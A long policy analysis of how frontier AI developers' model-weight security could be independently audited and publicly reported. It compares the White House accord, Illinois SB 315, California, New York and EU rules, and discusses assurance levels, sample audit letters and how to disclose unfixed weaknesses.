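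From June, the AICPA's staff planned to contact the lead reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices early in the process and help them choose which work to examine. Under the AICPA's "enhanced oversight" programme, a specialist also re-examines some of the reviewers' work. The programme is effective by the AICPA's own assessment.

The AICPA also warned auditors about their business ties to software vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) gives examples of arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence. In one, the vendor sells the software and the audit as a package and sets the auditor's fee. In others, the auditor gets most of its clients from one vendor, or has to finish by a date the vendor sets. Some contracts forbid the auditor and vendor to criticise each other, which could stop the auditor from telling a client that the software doesn't work. Advertising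 a "100% pass rate" may break the rules even if the vendor does the advertising.

These rules address a source of influence that the earlier discussion of who pays the auditor doesn't cover. Delve's clients paid for their audits, but if the allegations are right, the auditors mainly needed to please Delve, which could send them hundreds of clients. A software company that organised weight security audits for developers, or an insurer that required them, could gain the same power over auditors.

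### Who would check the auditors of AI developers?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit organisation could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that an auditor might qualify to judge weight security but not a model's behaviour. Finally, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent research on the quality of audits and publish the results.

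Some co-authors work for organisations that the proposal would affect, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already review developers, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and specialists in a new field are likely to work for organisations like these. Still, accreditation protects existing auditors from new competitors as well as the public from bad auditors, so somebody other than the first few auditors should decide who qualifies.

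Until such a body exists, the organization behind a standard can accredit the auditors itself, as AIUC does. AIUC watched Sensiba's first audit, which is a real check, but no outside body comparable to ANAB appears to check how AIUC chooses or disciplines auditors. ISO, by contrast, writes standards and leaves accreditation to national bodies. The payment card industry is closer to AIUC's model, since the council that maintains the card standard also approves the assessors.

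The PCAOB's methods would need changes for frontier AI. Its practice of hiding clients' names works because a big firm audits hundreds of companies. If one auditor examined only two developers, the label "Developer A" would not hide the company's identity, and readers could link a published deficiency to that company's defences. Deficiency rates would also be much less informative with so few audits. If inspectors found unsupported opinions in two out of six audits, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

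However, an inspector with only six audits could examine all of them every year, which would make a leaked list useless. It would only need to keep secret which controls and months it planned to re-check. It could do much of the re-checking from the auditor's working papers, in the auditor's secure room, without entering the developer's network. For example, it could check whether the auditor compared the approval log with the storage system's records for all six months.

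The shortage of experts would hurt peer review most. With three qualified firms, each would review a competitor that might later review it, and would learn secrets about that competitor's clients. Even in ordinary accounting, some doubt that there are enough reviewers. Minutes of the New York committee, in a packet from the New York State Education Department (2025), record that the AICPA considered its pool of peer reviewers adequate but that the reviewers themselves saw it differently.

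Accreditation needs fewer people, because a few assessors can cover the few audit firms, but they have to know enough about AI security to recognise a poor audit. Inspection needs full-time specialists, who could probably earn far more at a developer or an auditor. The KPMG leak shows what can happen when they move. Long waiting periods before such moves would reduce that risk but make recruitment harder. A government could lend specialists from its security services, as Britain did on the Huawei board, but a privately run inspectorate would depend on the state for its expertise, and developers might hesitate to let intelligence staff read about their systems.

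A shortage of auditors also makes it harder to punish them. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for Enron, only four very large firms remained, and regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another. If an oversight body for AI withdrew the accreditation of one of three audit firms, several developers might have no auditor for months. The body would therefore need smaller penalties, such as barring an individual or making a second team check each opinion before the firm signs it. The second check would take more of the scarce experts' time, but it would catch a bad opinion before the public read the letter.

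## What do the new AI laws and the White House accord require auditors to publish?

In July 2026 Illinois passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Two months later six companies made a similar commitment to the White House. California, New York and the European Union still rely mainly on documents that developers write themselves. Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. How much people outside the companies will learn from the new audits depends on the details of the law and the accord.

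### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
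2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, auditors therefore examine how models behave. The accord doesn't mention model weights or the people who might steal them. An auditor could still come across weight security while checking whether a model can send files out of the company's systems, but would have no reason to check whether an engineer can take a copy of the weights.

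According to Mondaq, the accord also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and the government doesn't select or approve the auditors. No agency supervises the companies, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies don't have to publish the audit reports, and the accord guarantees only that the board committee will see them, so a company could keep every commitment without telling the public anything about the results.

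On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to Reuters, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore be hired a month before the deadline for the standards it would presumably use to judge the controls. If the company asks the auditor to help write those standards, the auditor will later assess its own advice.

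The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called the accord nonbinding. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although both sell access to other developers' models through their clouds and so must store copies of the weights.

### Auditors named so far

ITPro reported that OpenAI counts the four assessors it announced in November towards its commitments under the accord. However, none of them is examining the security of model weights.

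In September, before the accord, Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better, and that there were no standards yet for this kind of work.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

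METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Groups in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says a good evaluator should be financially and operationally independent of the company. Accenture meets this condition only partly because it is a paid contractor.

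METR may write about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it could in principle report on how the company protects its weights. But the arrangement treats METR's researchers as colleagues who work on alignment, and assessing whether a foreign intelligence service could break in takes different skills. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named an auditor by 4 December.

### Does the accord bind anyone?

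Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, has argued that the duties of company directors also give it legal force. Kupor heads the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

Company law gives his argument some support. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, can hold directors liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks or knowingly ignore warnings. Suppose an auditor tells the board committee that nobody has monitored an internal model for a month, and the committee does nothing. If the model then breaks into a customer's network and the share price collapses, shareholders could use both the report and the signed accord as evidence against the directors.

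These lawsuits are hard to win, though, and because they protect the company and its shareholders, they could miss a foreign state's quiet theft of the weights, as the SEC's materiality test could. Directors also don't breach their duty just by hiring a poor auditor. A board that appointed a friendly firm, received a thin report and discussed it for an hour would have done roughly what the accord calls for.

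The argument is easiest to make about companies with many outside shareholders. Anthropic became one when it listed its shares on 19 November, which also brings it under the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Outside investors could sue the board but would struggle to replace it.

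Kupor also says the task force will check how companies carry out the accord and will work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC to apply existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The same article cites legal experts who warn that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not designed for AI models. Fraud law fits better when a company makes a false claim, for example that its auditor found no problems. A company that publishes nothing runs little risk of a fraud case, and the SEC's decision to drop the SolarWinds case weakens the threat further.

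Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, she says, a firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow audit scope and then report favourably on those controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an outside check on the auditors' work.

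Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so rules of this kind would help it against competitors without accreditation. It has also certified Anthropic's AI management system. Her description of the gap is still right, since Mondaq's reading of the text finds the same omissions. Her remedy deserves more caution because accreditation would favour established audit firms over groups like METR, which has published more about frontier developers than any of those firms. She concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

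Kupor and Desai could both be right. If a court held directors to the accord, they would have to hire an independent auditor, but the accord doesn't define that term.

The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it.

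### Illinois

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These developers are companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue, and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

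From the same date, each large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this framework as the "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. An auditor checking compliance with the act must therefore check whether the developer does what its framework says about weights.

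The meaning of "unreleased model weights" could be disputed. Most readers would take it to mean any weights the company hasn't made public, including those of a model it sells through its website. A developer might instead take it to mean the weights of models it hasn't launched yet, which would exclude the weights of its best-selling product from the audit.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor also may not have a financial interest in the developer. That would presumably rule out owning its shares, but it can't rule out audit fees, because the developer hires the auditor.

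The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, although Levi and colleagues' wording suggests that they receive only the redacted copy. If so, the attorney general would have to demand the rest in an investigation. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

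The duty to publish prevents one form of opinion shopping, in which a developer buries the official report. But developers don't seem to have to publish the results of trial audits, which Levi and colleagues suggest they consider running before the duty begins.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report, for example, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. An adverse report might do more damage through the reactions of customers and investors. It would also give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, which the law requires it to follow.

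The Illinois law could change before the first audit. The state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and a federal law could override it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent evaluation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the model for the other two state laws. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three very similar, "with the prominent exception" of the Illinois audit. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and a transparency report before they release a new model. In the report, developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they may lawfully report no involvement.

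The California law is clearest about redaction. A developer may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell an explained redaction, such as "we removed the names of our monitoring software for security reasons", from a silent omission. However, the developer decides what to cut, and nobody who has seen the full text comments on whether the justification is fair, something METR did for Anthropic.

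SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, so they may not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anybody.

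New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow the California template, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties match those in Illinois. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

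California has done more to address who may audit. Crowell & Moring reports that new laws the state adopted in autumn 2026 create a validation process for AI auditors. Two California bills had proposed similar measures. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. SB 813, as its sponsor first proposed it, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The final rules may differ considerably from these early versions.

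California has a register of auditors, but it is useful only if someone has to hire one, and California doesn't require frontier developers to. Illinois does require them to hire an auditor but, as far as the published summaries show, has no approved list. A developer could satisfy Illinois with an auditor from California's register, and the two states would then cover what Desai says the accord lacks, though no law requires them to coordinate.

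### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model, which plainly includes its weights, and for its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026.

Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused, though the act binds Meta too. Developers that follow the chapter must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they mean to withstand, including insiders and outside criminals, a step that none of the American texts includes.

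The code treats independent security reviews as one way for a developer to get assurance about its defences, mainly where its own staff lack the expertise, and does not require a yearly audit. If outsiders have done such a review, the developer should include their report, as far as confidentiality terms permit, in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The Commission can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

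Developers give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can omit from these summaries details that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials who handle the documents have a legal duty of confidentiality.

The Commission can impose much larger fines than Illinois can, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

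### Which of them would produce a public opinion on weight security?

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Promised | Required every year | Not required | No yearly audit, but outside security reviews in some cases |
| Subject | Controls on what models do | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework | None | The developer's defences, if a review takes place |
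| Weight security | Not mentioned | Included through the framework | In the framework, without an audit | Included |
| Who may audit | Anyone "independent" | A party with expertise in frontier model safety | No rule in these laws; California has a separate scheme | Experts the Commission appoints, or reviewers the developer hires |
| Barred conflicts | None specified | A financial interest in the developer | None | The Commission's experts must be independent |
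| Public document | None | Redacted report and summary, within 30 days | The developer's framework and transparency reports | Summaries by the developer, where necessary |
| Permitted redactions | No rule | Probably close to California's | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Security details and sensitive commercial information |
| Who gets the full version | The board committee | The developer; officials apparently get the redacted copy | The developer keeps it | The AI Office |
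| Start | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 in California, 1 January 2027 in New York | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million in California; as in Illinois in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Only Illinois would require a developer to publish an outside auditor's conclusion that covers the security of model weights. If the first audits cover a full year, their reports will come out in early 2029. Weight security will be one topic in the auditor's opinion on compliance with the whole law.

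Suppose the developer in the earlier example writes in its framework that a second employee approves every copy of the weights, and the Illinois auditor finds 2 of 40 approvals missing. If the auditor decides this is substantial compliance, the law as Levi and colleagues describe it doesn't make the auditor explain the two failures, so they might never reach the public. Otherwise, the report must explain them, but the developer can black out whatever it says would help a thief. The law doesn't seem to give the auditor a right to comment on those cuts.

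The developer could also make the test easier by promising only that "authorised staff" can copy the weights. An Illinois auditor would then be in much the same position as PwC at Facebook. But unlike Facebook's users, outsiders could at least see the promise getting weaker, because the framework is public and a developer that materially changes it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

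## What would a public letter on model weight security need to say?

The Illinois law seems to leave auditors a lot of freedom over what their public reports contain. Two groups of researchers have made more detailed proposals for what outsiders should receive, but neither proposal is specifically about model weights.

### What the two proposals would publish

Homewood and colleagues describe three packages for a company that hires a reviewer to check whether it follows its own safety framework. In the minimalist package, the company tells the public that a review took place but can keep the result to itself. In the more ambitious one, it publishes the overall result and privately sends a summary report to business customers, industry bodies and government. In the comprehensive one, it publishes the summary and shares the detailed results privately under confidentiality agreements.

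None of the packages includes a detailed public report, though Homewood and colleagues discuss one as an option. They think that it would give a company the strongest reason to fix its problems, but that readers might suspect the company of using redactions to hide bad findings.

The packages also differ in how deeply the reviewer looks. In a minimalist review, the reviewer reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes. In a comprehensive one, the reviewer also interviews staff, reads logs and tests systems. A company can mix the packages, so it could announce that it passed a review in which the reviewer read no logs. It could also schedule reviews for times when it expects to do well, because only the two more demanding packages call for one every twelve months.

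Brundage and colleagues would give the public a standard summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance. The scope section of the full report would list anything the auditor did not examine and explain why, including any cases where the company refused access. The company could write the public summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

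They also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when those conditions change. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger this.

### What each level of assurance supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Most of their examples concern what a model can do, so the sentences about weights in this table are invented.

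| Level | How the auditor works | What a letter on weights could say | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, mostly testing one system from outside, with some documents and interviews | "The company says it restricts copying, and we saw no glaring gap in its documents" | Any difference between the documents and what staff do |
| AAL-2 | At least several months, with samples of logs, incident records and interviews across departments | "In the systems we sampled, staff followed the approval rule" | Problems in other systems, and long-running concealment |
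| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision and constant monitoring | "The rule applied wherever the company keeps weights, and we would notice a major change" | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous work by several teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | "The rule held even if the company was trying to deceive us" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

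Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too shallow for weight security, because an auditor can test a model for weeks without learning who can copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company's security by its public service, and say that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

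Theft is hard to deal with even at the higher levels. One of the paper's examples of a small act with big consequences is someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 it suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. These dates look optimistic, since there is no clear sign that anyone has published an opinion on weight security at any level.

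The names of the levels could confuse readers. AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance", a term that already has its own meaning in accounting. A letter should therefore give the label and describe the work the auditor did.

### Two letters about the same developer

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has its weight security audited for January to June. Its lawyers would probably like a letter such as this:

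> We examined the Company's security controls over its model weights from January to June. Management is responsible for these controls, and we are responsible for expressing an opinion on them. We performed the procedures we considered necessary in the circumstances. No system of controls can prevent every breach. In our opinion, the controls operated effectively, in all material respects, to meet the Company's security objectives.

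All of it could be true, but the reader never finds out what the security objectives were. The same auditor could have written this instead:

> The Company claims that nobody can copy the weights of its models, released or unreleased, without a second employee's approval. We considered attacks by outside criminals and by one dishonest employee, but not by a foreign intelligence service or two employees working together. We examined the Company's two data centres, including the research cluster, but not one supplier's site, which holds copies of some older models. The audit covers January to June, but we give no conclusion on April because the Company, citing a legal dispute, refused to show us the storage system's records for that month. For the other five months, we conclude with reasonable assurance that the rule worked in all material respects. We tested 40 copy requests and found two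 without a second approval; we would have qualified our opinion at four. We also searched the storage records for copies that nobody had requested and found none. The hardest area to audit was the servers that run the models, whose administrators might copy weights from memory without making a request. We checked who has these rights and tried to move a harmless file out in the same way, but failed. This is our first audit of the Company. Its previous auditor has confirmed that it left last year without giving an opinion, after a disagreement about scope. The Company paid our fee in advance, and we do no other work for it. This letter lapses on 31 January, or earlier if the Company stores weights at a new site, drops the approval rule or discovers an unauthorised copy.

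Each line helps an honest reader, and some of them also help a thief.

| Line | What a reader learns | What a thief might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the auditor checked, so a weaker promise next year would stand out | Bribing one employee won't be enough |
| Attackers | The letter is no comfort to anyone worried about state hackers | Two employees together might succeed, as with any two-person rule |
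| Scope | The audit included the research cluster but not every copy of the weights | A supplier holds weights that the auditor did not examine |
| Period | How old the evidence is | Nothing useful |
| Access | The clean opinion has a gap, and the company caused it | Almost nothing about today's defences |
| Assurance | The auditor tested the rule and did not just ask about it | Someone compares requests with storage records |
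| Conclusion | How often the rule failed and how strict the auditor was | Staff sometimes skip the rule |
| Hardest area | The auditor thought about ways around the rule | Copying from memory is worth a try, which a competent thief already knows |
| Auditor | The company may have shopped for an opinion | Whose computers may hold notes on the defences |
| Expiry | When to stop relying on the letter | If it lapses early, something has changed |

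The sentence about the supplier is the riskiest because it gives a thief who knows the developer's suppliers a short list of places to try. But if the letter left it out, readers would assume that the audit covered every copy. The auditor could shorten it to "we did not examine every site", but then readers could not tell whether the unexamined site held an old model or the newest one. The developer can avoid the problem by deleting the copies at that site, or by having the auditor visit it, before the letter comes out.

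The refusal over April is brief but important, because something may have gone wrong that month. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. Under that rule, the auditor would have to decide whether a legal dispute was an adequate reason, and if it wasn't, the developer could lose its clean opinion.

Six months is a judgement about how quickly the defences change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of model behaviour to go out of date quickly because people invent new ways to trick models. They expect logging, access control and monitoring to change more slowly. A letter on weight security could therefore reasonably stay valid for longer than one on model behaviour.

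Publishing the period in advance could encourage the "review-time behavior" that Homewood and colleagues warn of, in which employees change their habits around the expected dates. For example, engineers might ask for a second approval every time until June and be less careful in July. An unannounced test in the autumn would help, as would a letter that lapsed if the developer failed the test.

### A weakness that nobody has fixed yet

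Suppose the auditor is about to sign in July when one of its testers finds that a single shared password opens the weight store on the research cluster. Hundreds of the researchers' programs rely on the password, so replacing it properly will take until October. The auditor decides its opinion must be adverse.

If the auditor publishes an adverse opinion immediately, the people who can act on it are mostly thieves, since the developer's customers can't do anything about the research cluster. Bad publicity might speed up the repair, but even a one-line opinion that mentioned access to the weights would alert thieves that it was a good time to try stealing them.

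If the auditor waits until October, it can safely disclose much more: that one stolen password would have been enough to reach the weights, that the problem had existed for fourteen months, that the repair took three months, and that the records show no theft but go back only six months. Outside experts would find these details useful. Until then, however, last year's clean letter remains on the developer's website, and a bank might sign a contract in August because of it. The developer could also let the repair drag into the next year, so the delay needs a limit, like the caps in the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents.

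The auditor could also tell a regulator in July and the public later. American nuclear plants work under a version of this system, although the regulator does the inspecting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds the details of security findings to keep them from possible adversaries, but it has published the cover letters of its inspection reports since 8 May 2006, according to its *ROP List of Security Inspection Report Cover Letters*. EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* reports that the cover letter states whether inspectors found security problems, and that the plant has either corrected them or taken other action to compensate for them, but does not describe the problems.

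The NRC also publishes totals. In its summary for 2025, it counted 64 security findings, 48% fewer than the year before. Most were of very low significance. Two led to escalated enforcement, and the details of each one are in a separate document that the public can't see.

The developer needs until October to replace the password, but it could probably take a compensating action within a few days, such as moving its most valuable weights off the cluster or, with some disruption to its researchers, cutting the cluster's outside connections. Once the auditor has tested that measure, an adverse letter is much less dangerous. The letter could come out in August and state that the developer had failed, that a temporary measure was in place and that the details would follow after the repair.

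It therefore seems best for an auditor of model weights to tell a regulator at once, then test a temporary measure, then publish the adverse conclusion, and add the details after the repair or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. If no temporary measure is possible, the auditor has to choose between warning the public and protecting the weights, and delaying the warning up to a fixed limit is probably less harmful.

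No American agency has the kind of power over model weights that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear plants. The EU's AI Office comes closer, but giving it a description of a security weakness would create one more place from which that description could be stolen.

A letter could disclose some weaknesses immediately. For example, it could state that the developer couldn't keep out a leading intelligence service, as long as it left out the auditor's reasons for that conclusion. The repair may take years, and such a service can probably work out for itself that it could get in.

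### What a late letter gives away

Holding back a letter because of an unfixed weakness can reveal that the weakness exists. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 letters are due on 1 August. Auditors find a serious weakness in 100 cases and hold those letters back. Of the other 900 letters, 45 (5%) are late for ordinary reasons, such as illness or slow legal review. Anyone who sees that a developer's letter is missing on 2 August, including a potential thief, can infer a 69% chance that the developer has a serious unfixed weakness (100/145).

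A longer gap between the audit and the publication date would let most developers finish repairs in time. If 80 of the 100 did so, and the number of ordinary delays stayed the same, the chance that a late letter meant an unfixed weakness would be 31% (20/65). But a longer gap would also remove most of the ordinary delays. If only 5 of those were left, the chance would be 80% (20/25). Late letters would therefore be rarer and more alarming, and the information in every letter would be older by the time it was published.

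Leaving out a standard sentence can also reveal a weakness. If auditors normally write "we know of no serious weakness that remains unfixed", readers will notice when a letter doesn't include it. To avoid this, every letter could carry the same warning that it may omit weaknesses the company is still repairing. This would make all the letters slightly less reassuring, including those for developers with no unfixed weaknesses.

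An early lapse is harder to disguise. The second letter above lapses if the developer discovers an unauthorised copy, so withdrawing it would come close to announcing a theft. If the letter also lapses for harmless reasons, such as a new storage site, outsiders have other possible explanations. But it would be wrong to leave a clean letter in place to hide a theft, because customers would be relying on a statement that the auditor knew was out of date.

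Developers may also see a reason never to publish a first letter, because a company that later skips a year will face questions, while one that has never published can say that it doesn't comment on security. Homewood and colleagues point out that merely announcing that a review took place might lead to speculation and questions from government. Requiring all developers by law to publish on the same date would remove most of this disadvantage.

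### The auditor as a target

Naming the auditor in the letter shows thieves who else knows about the developer's defences. Homewood and colleagues note that a company can make its reviewers less of a target by keeping their identities private. But an anonymous auditor has no public reputation to lose, and readers couldn't check its independence or its history with the company. It makes more sense to name the auditor and limit what a thief could steal from it.

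Homewood and colleagues cite the theft of customer data from the American bank Capital One as evidence that a reviewer might misuse what it learns. In their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the bank's storage.

News coverage of the 2022 trial gives a different picture. *Former AWS employee convicted in 2019 Capital One hack* (SiliconANGLE, 2022) reports that the thief, Paige Thompson, left AWS in 2016, three years before the break-in. *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022) reports the prosecutors' account that she built a tool to search for misconfigured AWS accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers. If the prosecutors were right, she found the bank by scanning, and the case is poor evidence about reviewers. Her old job may still have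 taught her what to look for, which is a reason to worry about former auditors as well as current ones.

Ordinary security failures seem more likely than a corrupt auditor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists stolen login details, access that stays open after the work ends, and accidental exposure among the main risks. Its example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023 after Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers.

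That study concerns people who test models, some of whom need the weights to do their work. An auditor of weight security needs to know who can access the weights but doesn't need a copy. A break-in at the auditor would therefore expose a description of the developer's defences, which is bad, but not the model itself. If one firm audited five developers, a single break-in could expose the defences of all five.

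Brundage and colleagues suggest newer protections than reading rooms and escorts, such as giving auditors monitored company laptops and using AI to summarise documents without the secret parts. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method for proving a statement about data without showing the data. A developer could in principle prove that every entry in its log has two approvals while hiding all the names. The method still takes too much computing power for practical use at scale, and the proof wouldn't show that the log was complete.

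A developer could also have its own staff do more of the audit. Gomez and colleagues find that in-house audit teams expose less information than outside firms but raise more doubts about independence. They see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists who get different degrees of access. For weights, internal staff could test the alarm thresholds, and an outside auditor could repeat a few of the tests on the developer's premises. The public letter would have to make clear who ran which tests.

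### Three views of the compromise

Some critics would publish far more than a letter. Companies have commercial reasons to call things secret, and the best attackers may already have read whatever the redactions hide. Outsiders also catch what insiders miss. For example, no one noticed hundreds of nearly identical SOC 2 reports until a leak. Britain published detailed findings about Huawei's software. In the US, NRC (2008) describes an earlier period when the regulator made public most information about nuclear plants' security performance, including descriptions of violations, and withheld only what specifically needed protection.

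The American regulator ended that openness in 2004. It said it wanted to keep information from adversaries, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that anyone had used the reports to plan an attack. There is a strong case for publishing more test results and more of the auditor's disagreements with the company, but a weak one for publishing more about alarm thresholds and unfixed problems.

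Other critics think letters do harm and that only governments should see the evidence. They argue that readers remember "clean opinion" and forget the scope, as they could easily have done with PwC's favourable report on Facebook. Judging defences against a foreign intelligence service takes classified knowledge that private auditors lack, and Brundage and colleagues themselves expect AAL-4 to need government involvement. Each private firm with access to the evidence is also another target for attackers. On this view, a misleading letter is worse for the public than no letter, because people would rely on it.

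That argument is most convincing when it concerns the most capable attackers. But a government can hold the evidence and do nothing useful with it, as the FTC did with PwC's report. Customers and foreign governments would have to trust that government without seeing anything. Homewood and colleagues add that companies may censor themselves if officials are going to read the details. Secrecy would not prevent false confidence either, since people would probably take a government's silence as approval. The NRC sees all the evidence about nuclear plants and still publishes a short letter for each inspection.

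Supporters of letters call them a workable minimum. A letter like the longer one above reveals little that a thief could use, and it lets readers see whether the developer narrowed the scope, refused access or changed its auditor. It also commits the developer to a specific claim, which a court or a journalist can later compare with what happened. Developers could start publishing such letters now, without waiting for AAL-3 or a new agency.

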